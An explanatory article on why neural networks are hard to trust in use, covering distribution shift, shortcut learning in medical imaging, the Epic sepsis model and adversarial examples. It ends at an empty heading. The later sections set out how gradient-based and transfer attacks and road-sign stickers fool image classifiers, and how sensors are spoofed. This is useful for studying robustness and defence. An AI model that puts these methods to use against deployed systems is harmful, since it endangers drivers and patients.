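# Brittleness, opacity and spoofing: why neural networks are hard to trust in deployment

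## What do brittleness, opacity and spoofing mean for a neural network in use?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than on rules that somebody wrote. Engineers set the weights by repeatedly running the network on example data and correcting its errors. Neural networks read medical scans and road signs, help to steer cars and answer questions in ordinary language. Many score very well in tests but are still hard to rely on in use because of brittleness, opacity and spoofing. Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance when inputs or conditions differ from those of training and testing. Opacity means that people have no usable explanation of why a network gives the outputs it does. Spoofing is the deliberate use of an input that makes a system report something false.

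A camera system that reads road signs can be brittle, opaque and open to spoofing. It may fail in snow because its training images contained none. It may misread a 30 sign as an 80 on a clear day, and nobody, including its makers, can say why. Someone may also get it to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign by putting a few stickers on the sign.

### How a network learns, and how engineers test it

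The sign reader receives an image as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. Successive layers of multiplication and addition turn these numbers into a score for each type of sign, and its answer is the type with the highest score. The multipliers are the network's weights, and ResNet50, an image network of moderate size, has 25.6 million of them.

The usual way to set them is supervised learning, which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology report from the US standards institute NIST, describe as fitting a model to labelled examples so as to minimise a loss function. The loss is a measure of error. A common choice is $L = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct sign: at $p = 0.9$ the loss is about 0.1, at $p = 0.01$ about 4.6. For each weight, the training program works out whether a slight increase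 would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply, and then moves the weight a small step downhill:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step. The program repeats this step many thousands of times on new batches of images. Nothing in this process specifies what a stop sign is for, so the network can learn any pattern in the pixels that lowers the loss. That includes shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but not in general.

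A network could also lower its loss by memorising the examples, so engineers hold some images back from training and measure accuracy on those. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, collected 1,267,558 images of 454 types of sign and used 1,033,947 for training and 233,611 for testing. Some of the images are rotated, brightened or blurred copies of others. The researchers put each original and its copies in the same set, so that a network couldn't score well by recognising near-duplicates of its training images. ResNet50 got 92.6% of the test images right, and CLIP, a larger network that had earlier learned to match pictures with text, got 95.3%.

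These figures are very precise. If the test images are independent draws, chance moves the 92.6% by only about a tenth of a percentage point either way. But that precision applies to images from this collection, in which each type of sign makes up the same share of the test images as of the training images. Applying the figure to a road next winter requires assuming that images from that road will resemble the collection. The test cannot check this assumption, because every test image comes from the collection. When the assumption fails, the difference is called distribution shift.

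To test the networks on unfamiliar regions, Zhao and colleagues retrained them for each of ten existing sets of sign images, leaving out that set and, except for one set with worldwide coverage, every image from the same region. ResNet50 then averaged 89.0% and CLIP 93.5%. The images differ from those in the ordinary test, so the drop does not measure the effect of geography alone. The drop was still mild, so a network does not necessarily fail in an unfamiliar region. Results varied between sets. ResNet50 scored 95.1% on Belgian signs and 84.6% on Polish ones, where CLIP scored 97.2%.

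### Snow, an unexplained misreading and a sticker

Neural networks are useful because they can generalise to some extent beyond their training data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a network that learned to tell cats from dogs in black and white photographs. It will probably manage colour photographs too, but it cannot give the right answer for a fish. A network is brittle when it fails on inputs that seem, to a person, as close to the training data as the colour photographs are.

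For years nobody could say how much snow affected sign detection, because the public collections of sign images included little severe weather. Temel, Alshawi and colleagues (2019) pointed out this gap in *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* and added simulated snow, rain, haze and other disturbances to driving videos at five levels of severity. Under severe conditions, the precision of the algorithms they compared (the share of reported signs that were real) fell by 0.17 on average, and their recall (the share of real signs found) by 0.28. Some of that loss is not specific to the algorithms, since small or distant signs are nearly invisible to people too at the highest level. Withholding a condition from training isolates brittleness more cleanly. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) does this by training detectors only on clear daytime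 scenes and then testing them in fog, rain, snow and at night.

Data from the chipmaker Qualcomm suggest that much of the accuracy a neural network loses in use is lost on unfamiliar kinds of images. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a sign detector trained on images from 14 European countries. On test images from the same source, it reached an average precision of 0.55, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding signs and outlining them accurately. On Qualcomm's own images, from more than 60 countries, it scored 0.38. A detector trained on Qualcomm's images scored 0.65 on them, so they were not simply too hard, though this detector also had about 300 times as many labelled objects to learn from, which may explain part of the gain. The full system, which combines a camera with LiDAR, a laser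 scanner that measures distance, missed 0.27% of signs in heavy snow and 0.52% in clear weather. These are the company's figures for its own product, and the snowy and clear images came from different roads, but they make it hard to argue that snow alone prevents a system from reading signs.

A neural network can be opaque without being secret. Carmakers do keep their sign readers closed to outsiders, but a sign reader would still be opaque if it were published. Anyone who holds a network can read all 25.6 million weights and replay every multiplication that led to "80", but that record contains no reason a person could check, such as a smear of snow that closed the gap in a 3. In *Can We Rely on AI?*, Higham (2023) took a network that correctly labelled a photograph of a golden retriever and changed the photograph's pixels too slightly for the eye to notice, and the network then labelled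 it a cabbage butterfly. Higham had full access to the network's inner workings, and he concluded that no valid after-the-fact explanation of the new label exists.

His altered photograph is an adversarial example, an input changed, often slightly, to make a network get it wrong. Stickers on a road sign can also fool a network, by hiding a real sign from it or making it detect a false one.

### False signals and misread signals

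Engineers spoke of spoofing sensors before anyone worried about stickers that fool neural networks. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a survey of attacks, uses the word for hardware that fabricates or injects signals while a sensor is collecting data, and mentions a yacht that left its course in 2013 because of false GPS signals. Another survey, *SoK* (2022), lists ways to attack self-driving cars: laser pulses that add points to a LiDAR scan, radio signals that make radar detect objects that are not there, and light shone straight into a camera. The network may then work perfectly and the system will still report something false, because its input is false.

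When a stop sign has a sticker on it, the camera records the sign and sticker accurately, but the network misreads the image.

The difference between the two kinds of spoofing affects which defences work. According to a news feature in Communications of the ACM, one approach in a US military research programme is to run several sensors at once and check that they agree with one another and with what is known about the world. This could catch a false GPS position, which may well contradict the car's other instruments. It may not catch an altered stop sign, because a second camera would also record the sign accurately, stickers included, and a similar network might misread it in the same way. An attack can also combine both kinds of spoofing. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes one that used false LiDAR signals to fool the learned model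 that interprets the scan, and so affect the car's driving decisions.

### Accident, attack and the average

The failure in snow is accidental, but someone causes the failure with the stickers deliberately, perhaps after trying several patterns. Research communities tend to focus on one kind of failure or the other. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, exclude from their report flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy. The distinction matters less to the person in the car, since the same network has to withstand both. Average accuracy, the figure most often reported when a network is put into use, is a poor guide to how well it will handle either.

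An average error rate can mislead about accident risk because it pools conditions in proportions that a given driver does not meet. Lazar and colleagues report that their system missed 0.49% of signs overall, 0.32% on urban roads and 1.16% on highways. The highway rate is more than twice the overall rate, so the average understates the risk of a missed sign for someone who drives mostly on highways. Averages also hide weaker performance on rare signs. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, ResNet50 scored 92.6% overall but 83.8% on types of sign with fewer than 40 test images, which have little effect on the total because they are rare.

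A network's average accuracy does not predict how often it will fail under attack. Accuracy is the probability of a right answer on an image drawn at random from some population, but an attacker chooses the image. Suppose a network reads 99.9% of all sign images correctly. A motorist who meets signs by chance sees one error in a thousand. An attacker who finds a single design that the network misreads can print it, fix it to a post and cause an error in nearly every passing car that runs the network, even though the network's accuracy over all sign images is still 99.9%.

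In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published sticker attacks on four car models sold in the United States. Of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack they tested, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the papers that proposed the attacks, which is evidence that cars on the market are harder to fool than laboratory networks. Against certain functions, however, the attack worked every time. An attacker who had tested the combinations beforehand would choose the ones that work, so the 6.67% applies only to an attacker who picks a car and a sign blindly.

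By the same reasoning, a long record of driving without incident is good evidence about the risk of accidents under the same conditions, but weak evidence about the risk from attacks if nobody tried to attack the car.

### How one weakness feeds another

Because neural networks are opaque, engineers cannot read a network's reasons from its weights and list the conditions under which those reasons fail. They have to guess which conditions to test, and CSET notes that humans cannot always intuit which inputs will be meaningfully different for a model. For example, *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026), a study of winter driving data that includes very heavy snowfall from Michigan, found that LiDAR detection can improve with heavier snowfall, although most people would expect it to get worse. It also found that the complexity of the object matters more than that of the surroundings. Engineers who ranked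 test conditions by how bad the weather looked would have put their effort in the wrong place.

Attackers can exploit brittleness. A sticker that a driver would ignore can fool a network because the network relies on patterns that mean nothing to the driver. People can be fooled too, for instance by camouflage. But Bruce Draper, who managed the US military programme, told Communications of the ACM that the shock with artificial systems is that "what fools them is different".

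Opacity usually hampers the attacker less than the defender. An attacker with access to the network can find a damaging change by reusing the calculation from training, but computing how the loss responds to each pixel instead of each weight, and then changing the pixels to increase the loss. An attacker who sees only the outputs can estimate those responses by trial. Neither attacker needs to know why the network produces its outputs, but the defender does, both before and after a failure. When a sign is misread, the system's log may contain the same wrong label whether dirt or deliberate stickers caused the error.

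### Trust and trustworthiness

Whether these weaknesses hurt anyone also depends on what people expect of the system. Trust is a person's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the thing trusted. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls a system trustworthy to a contract, meaning some stated thing it is supposed to do, if it is capable of keeping that contract. A network that reads road signs can therefore be trustworthy on dry summer roads but not in snow. The paper counts trust as warranted only when it depends on trustworthiness, so that people would trust a worse system less. Trust that comes from an attractive dashboard display is unwarranted, because the display would raise trust just as much if the network behind it were poor.

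Suppose a driver has watched the display agree with the road all summer. She has come to trust it, and for summer roads that trust is warranted. If the training data contained no heavy snow, the system becomes less trustworthy when the first heavy snow falls. Her trust doesn't fall with it, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement, may keep it high. Stickers on a sign can create the same gap between her trust and the system's trustworthiness in good weather.

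The safety concern is the gap between trust and trustworthiness, more than the level of either alone. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), following the human-factors researchers Lee and See, explains that too much trust relative to a system's trustworthiness leads to misuse and too little leads to disuse. A weak system whose users know its limits can be fairly safe. Disuse also has drawbacks, and *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) counts blanket rejection as a failure alongside blind acceptance. A driver who switches the sign reader off after one absurd error loses its help with the signs she would have missed herself.

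## Why do networks fail when conditions change?

These failures begin with distribution shift, but some shifts do little harm. The damage depends largely on what the network learned, which is hard to know in advance. The network may have learned a shortcut that stops working when conditions change. Training may also be underspecified, meaning it can produce networks with equal test scores that behave differently in use.

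Much of the evidence comes from hospitals, where researchers can take a model trained on one hospital's patients and run it on another's.

### What changes in a distribution shift

Each hospital has its own mix of X-ray images and diagnoses. $P(x, y)$ describes the mix at one hospital by giving the probability that image $x$ occurs with diagnosis $y$. A test on held-out X-rays from that hospital estimates the network's accuracy under $P$. A second hospital has a different mix, $Q(x, y)$, and the network may be more or less accurate there.

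The second hospital may use a different make of scanner, so its images look different. The disease may also be rarer there, in which case a larger share of the network's alarms will be false even if it reads each image as well as before. Suppose a network flags 90% of patients who have pneumonia and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. If 34% of X-rays show pneumonia, 82% of its alarms are right, but that falls to 8% if only 1% of X-rays do.

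After a shift, a feature can also stop predicting the diagnosis. A network that relied on that feature can go from excellent to useless even if image quality looks unchanged.

### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated this by training a network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify the shapes by position rather than appearance.

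The training images gave the network no reason to use shape instead of position, though a person would say it got the task wrong. Both rules separated the stars from the moons, and so did counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller. Any of these rules would have lowered the loss. The most common loss function also encourages a network to stop learning once it has found one simple predictor. The network's design also affects which rules it can learn. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have used position in this way.

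Shortcuts in real data tend to come from ordinary habits. Cows usually stand on grass, so networks have learned to rely on grass and then failed on a cow at the beach. BERT, an early language model, did better than chance at picking the right line of argument in one collection of texts by detecting words such as "not". Once researchers removed those cues, it dropped to chance. (Later models and the agents built on them can still be sensitive to how a request is worded.)

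The same thing can happen with X-rays. Suppose that half the patients at a hospital have pneumonia, and that a marker on the X-ray agrees with the diagnosis 95% of the time, perhaps because technicians there use a particular machine for the sickest patients. A network that goes by the marker scores 95% on held-out X-rays from that hospital. At a new hospital, where half the patients also have pneumonia but the marker has nothing to do with it, the network's accuracy is

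$$P(\text{marker}) \times \tfrac{1}{2} + P(\text{no marker}) \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

It does no better than a coin, however common the marker is.

A network that also looks at the lungs can lose just as much accuracy. Suppose the lungs give the right answer 90% of the time at every hospital, and the two clues err independently. When the clues disagree at the training hospital, the odds that the marker is right are $0.95 \times 0.10$ to $0.05 \times 0.90$, or about 2 to 1, so the most accurate rule there is to follow the marker every time. The lungs affect only the network's confidence, which is 99% when the clues agree and 68% when they don't. When the clues disagree at the new hospital, the network still follows the marker with 68% confidence, but it is right only 10% of the time.

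In real X-rays, signs of disease vary in strength, and a very clear shadow could outweigh a marker, so an actual network would probably score above 50%. But no amount of further training on X-rays from the first hospital would stop it from relying on the marker, because the marker is the better clue there.

### Tests that change the conditions on purpose

Researchers expose shortcuts by building test sets that differ from the training data in a chosen way. In vision, they usually start with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. ImageNet-C adds 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, pixelation and simulated snow, to the standard test photographs at five levels of intensity. ImageNet-V2 is a milder test made up of new photographs, which researchers gathered by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. ObjectNet contains new photographs of familiar objects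 in unusual settings, at odd angles and from different viewpoints. Brittleness is the difference between a network's accuracy on the standard test and on the altered one.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, used two of these test sets to find out how far a network's standard test score determines its behaviour on other data. They trained ResNet-50 fifty times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes chance details such as the starting weights. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger network first trained on about 300 million images, by varying the last stage of its training. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between versions in brackets. The corruptions are at their strongest level.

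| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The fifty ResNets scored almost the same on the standard test, but their scores on pixelated images varied about twenty times as much. The researchers found no clear correlation between standard scores and scores on any of the corruptions, so an engineer could have learned almost nothing from the standard scores about which ResNet handled pixelation best.

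This is what underspecification predicts. In the X-ray example, the marker gave the right answer 95% of the time and the lungs 90%, so repeated training should produce the same bad habit each time. If the lungs were also right 95% of the time, a network trained from one seed might rely on the lungs and a network trained from another might rely on the marker. Both would get the same test score, and nobody would know which one they had until it was used at another hospital.

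However, the seed accounts for only a small part of the drop in accuracy. Pixelation lowered the fifty ResNets' accuracy by an average of 56 points, while the standard deviation between seeds was 2.4. D'Amour and colleagues call their method conservative because changing the seed explores only a few of the networks that could pass the test. That is fair, but the table is still better evidence that standard training produces brittle networks than that brittleness depends on the seed.

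The luck could matter more in medicine, where smaller differences affect patients. The same team trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The versions differed more on the new camera than on the standard test, and the new camera's smaller sample would not easily explain the gap. Two versions had nearly identical calibration (how well stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right) on all four familiar cameras, but clearly different calibration on the new one. A similar experiment with skin conditions gave weaker results. Accuracy varied between versions for some skin types, but the variation looked like more than chance for only one type.

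### Pneumonia and COVID-19 on X-rays

In the best-known hospital study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

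A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two places, and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The study's other figures suggest that the gap arose because the first score was inflated, not because the Indiana X-rays were unfamiliar. The same network scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within the NIH alone, both lower than its score in Indiana. The combined score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia and only 1.2% of the NIH ones did, so a model could do well by identifying the source of each X-ray. A rule that used only the hospital scored 0.861.

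Networks can identify which hospital an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained one to do this, and it recognised 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. It relied partly on the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to reveal the hospital.

To test whether differences in disease rates encourage this shortcut, the researchers built artificial cohorts with the same overall rate of pneumonia but varied the rate at each hospital. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on held-out X-rays and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the held-out score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its scores are imprecise, but the gap in the unbalanced cohort is too large for that imprecision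 to explain.

Training and testing within one hospital does not avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell every time which of the two a portable X-ray came from. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so differences between the scanners could help a network predict the diagnosis.

COVID-19 detection is a more extreme case. Early in the pandemic, many teams took their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources also separated positive from negative. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive X-rays, many of them cropped from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Networks trained on it did very well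 on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

The researchers then looked for the cause. The gap remained with simpler models and with a stricter definition of a positive X-ray. When the researchers swapped the left and right markers between one positive and one negative image, the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose about a millionfold, far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. This result comes from a single pair of images, but it fits the other evidence.

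Testing at another hospital is the standard safeguard against shortcuts, but it doesn't catch all of them. DeGrave and colleagues found that their networks relied on differences in how patients were positioned, and that some of these differences also appeared in the Spanish data. A shortcut like that raises the score in both places. Zech and colleagues describe one that would occur almost anywhere. Patients with a collapsed lung are often treated with a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It could score well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients it is meant to find in the emergency department.

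Careful data collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes a search of four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for two shortcuts, differences in sharpness and in contrast. The search found both in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, and neither in the three collections that medical professionals had curated. The curated collections may still contain other shortcuts, since the search covered only two. DeGrave and colleagues had also trained networks on X-rays from a single region of Spain, expecting fewer shortcuts, but those networks did badly on outside data too. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason why the first year of COVID-19 research produced no clinically viable X-ray models.

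### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The first version was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements and turns the total into a probability. Although it was not a neural network, it still depended on its training data, which shows that much of this problem does not come from the complexity of neural networks.

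*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic's documents gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* (Fierce Healthcare). At the hospital's alert threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

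Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The gap between 0.63 and 0.76 therefore reflects both a change of patients and a change in how sepsis was identified.

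Comparisons between hospitals are cleaner evidence of distribution shift. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once, which are arguably the hospitals that needed it most.

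Epic's second version, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees, so it is also not a neural network. Epic lets each hospital adjust it using records of its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same health systems. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the second version, so this time the outside results were close to the developer's or better.

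That is progress, though the model's design changed along with the local adjustment, and the study cannot separate their effects. It also left out between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because those patients met the criteria in the first hour, before a blood count was available. A given score still didn't mean the same thing everywhere. To catch 60% of the remaining cases, the University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 out of 100 and Emory Healthcare needed one of 37. At that level of sensitivity, between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged did not have sepsis. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. In August 2025 more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

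### Does broader training data cure brittleness?

There is good evidence that training on far more varied data reduces these failures, though not that it eliminates them. BiT lost 31 points to pixelation, compared with 56 for ResNet-50, and it classified twice as many ObjectNet photographs correctly. BiT is also a much bigger network, so not all of the improvement comes from its data.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tried to measure the trend across 36 image models, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered test photographs in six ways, including the ImageNet-C corruptions, artistic renditions and geometric patterns laid over the image. The paper calls these attacks, but they are fixed alterations that nobody tuned to a particular network, so they tell us something about accidental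 failure too. The failure rate is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the alteration. On average it followed

$$\text{failure rate (\%)} = 55.5 - 3.16 \, \log_{10}(\text{number of training images}).$$

Increasing the data about 18,000 times, from 1.2 million images to 22 billion, takes the rate from 36% to 23%, or about 3 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Even this may overstate the effect of data, because models trained on more data also tended to be larger, and a tenfold increase in size went with a drop of 13 points.

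The choice of data seems to matter more than the amount. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on carefully selected images and had a failure rate of 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images from the web had slightly higher failure rates.

People did better than most of the networks on the hardest patterns. Six volunteers sorted the altered photographs into ten categories and averaged over 93% accuracy at every level of difficulty, while most of the networks often became much less accurate even at the easiest level. The exception was a ResNet-50 that the researchers had trained on such patterns. Training of this kind also helped with patterns that had a different structure, but not with patterns in different colours.

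Newer models that take both images and text still do worse than people on some tasks. Wang, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, asked three of them, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to spot actual or imminent robot collisions in short simulated clips. The best model scored 56 out of 100, and a human expert scored 74. This is weak evidence of brittleness, because even the expert found the task hard and there is no easier, familiar version to compare it with.

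Adding training data from a new source can remove a shortcut that more data from the same source would leave in place. In the X-ray example, a million more images from the first hospital would leave the marker right 95% of the time. Adding an equal number from the second hospital would cut its average accuracy to 72.5%, and the lungs, at 90%, would become the better clue. But a network that recognises the hospital could average 92.5% by following the marker at the first and the lungs at the second, and Zech and colleagues showed that networks recognise hospitals almost perfectly. Neither the training data nor the test determines what such a network would do at a third hospital.

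Broad data also make unfamiliar cases rarer, by an amount that depends on how many kinds of rare case there are. Suppose that 1% of the cases a system handles in use belong to a million different rare kinds, each of which turns up once in 100 million cases. If the training images are drawn at random from the same distribution, a set of $n$ images misses any given rare kind with a probability of about $e^{-n/10^8}$. With 1.2 million training images, nearly all of that 1% belongs to kinds missing from the training set. With 100 million, the missing kinds still account for 0.37% of cases in use, and with a billion they account for almost none.

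That calculation is optimistic about collecting more data, because it assumes that one example is enough to learn from and that the world stays the same after engineers collect the training data. A hospital may buy a scanner that did not exist when the network was trained, and no collection of X-rays from before the pandemic, however large, could have contained a case of COVID-19.

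## How can someone make a network see what is not there?

Broader training data help with conditions that turn up by chance, but much less against a person who designs an input to cause a mistake, because such an input might never turn up by chance.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They took an image that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and had a computer search for the smallest change that would make the network output that label:

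$$\text{minimise } \lVert r \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l.$$

Here $x$ is the image, $r$ the change, $l$ the wrong label and $f$ the network. Solving this exactly is hard when $f$ is a deep network, so the researchers searched for a change that kept the size of $r$ and the loss for label $l$ low. In every network they studied, they found a barely visible change that produced a wrong label for every image they tried. AlexNet, an image network from 2012, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich".

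A small network's errors on handwritten digits depended on how the images were changed, not just on how much. With brightness running from 0 to 1, designed changes of about 0.06 per pixel made it mislabel every digit. Random noise more than fifteen times as strong made the digits hard for people to read, yet the network still labeled half of them correctly.

### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that even a very simple model has this weakness. Suppose a model multiplies each input value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results to get a score, $w \cdot x$, where a high score means "stop sign". An attacker may change each input by at most $\varepsilon$. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds $\varepsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and subtracts $\varepsilon$ wherever it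 is negative. The score then rises by

$$\sum_i w_i \cdot \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(w_i) = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

Every term in the sum is positive, so nothing cancels out.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 inputs. Suppose each weight has a size of 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is 2/255, which is two steps on the 256-step brightness scale of ordinary image files and too little for most people to notice. The score moves by

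$$\frac{2}{255} \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \approx 11.8.$$

If the attacker chose the sign of each change by tossing a coin, most of the changes would cancel out. The typical shift would grow with the square root of the number of inputs, not with the number itself:

$$\frac{2}{255} \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.03.$$

The designed change moves the score almost 400 times as far as the random one, although both alter every input by the same amount. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, as in logistic regression, a score of 6.9 corresponds to a 99.9% probability of a stop sign. The designed change lowers the score by 11.8, which cuts that probability to 0.7%, while the random change leaves it at 99.9%.

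The result depends on the assumed weight size of 0.01. If the weights shrank in proportion as images gained pixels, the shift would not grow. But with weights of 0.01 the shift is large, since a photograph whose pixels were unrelated to the signs of the weights would typically score only about 2 in either direction.

Goodfellow and his co-authors tried this on a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range raised the error rate to 99%. The change to the pixels is big, but the digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them easily.

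### From one step to a search

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, because the effect of a pixel depends on all the others. Instead of weights, an attacker with access to the network uses the slope of the loss for each pixel of the image in hand. These slopes make up the gradient, $\nabla_x L$. The one-step attack changes every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

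$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

This made one kind of deep network misclassify handwritten digits 89.4% of the time, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that a single step caused errors on 63% to 69% of ImageNet images for values of $\varepsilon$ from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 scale. In a linear model, a step sixteen times as large would move the score sixteen times as far. The error rate hardly changed, which suggests that the slopes at the original image predict the score well only close to that image.

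An iterated attack gets around this by taking many small steps. The attacker computes the slopes, moves each pixel very slightly, and repeats the process on the new image. Whenever a pixel has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, the attacker brings it back to the limit, so the final image stays within the same bounds as in a one-step attack. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits researchers in 2016 with extending the one-step attack in this way. They also showed how to aim for a particular wrong label, by lowering the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the right one.

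### Why an attack on one network works on another

Security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker knows, wants and can change. In the attacks described so far, the attacker has the network's weights. Carmakers don't publish theirs, but an attacker can often train or download a different network, design an adversarial example for it, and use that example on the target.

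Szegedy and colleagues tested this on three small networks that read handwritten digits. Networks A and B had different designs but learned from the same 30,000 images. Network C had the same design as A and learned from 30,000 other images. The table shows the error rate in per cent.

| Test images | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered to fool A | 100 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| The same alterations, strengthened to 0.1 | 100 | 98 | 43 |
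| Random noise of strength 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

The smallest change that fools A barely affects C. An attacker who makes a somewhat more visible change fools C almost half the time, without access to C or any of its training images.

Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image steadily in the direction of an attack and found that the wrong answers formed one long unbroken stretch. An attacker therefore needs only roughly the right direction and enough distance. Two networks trained for the same task tend to learn similar functions, so a direction that raises the loss of one will often raise the loss of the other. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier guessed that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, each very improbable but scattered so densely that every image has one nearby, which would make it odd for two networks to share them.

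Different models also tend to make the same mistake. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Voting did not help much. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve networks trained from different random seeds, and an attack designed for just one of them still made the group wrong 87.9% of the time.

Attacks transfer much less reliably between networks that differ more. The original papers on three sticker attacks against road signs reported success rates of 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8% on unfamiliar networks.

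### Rival explanations

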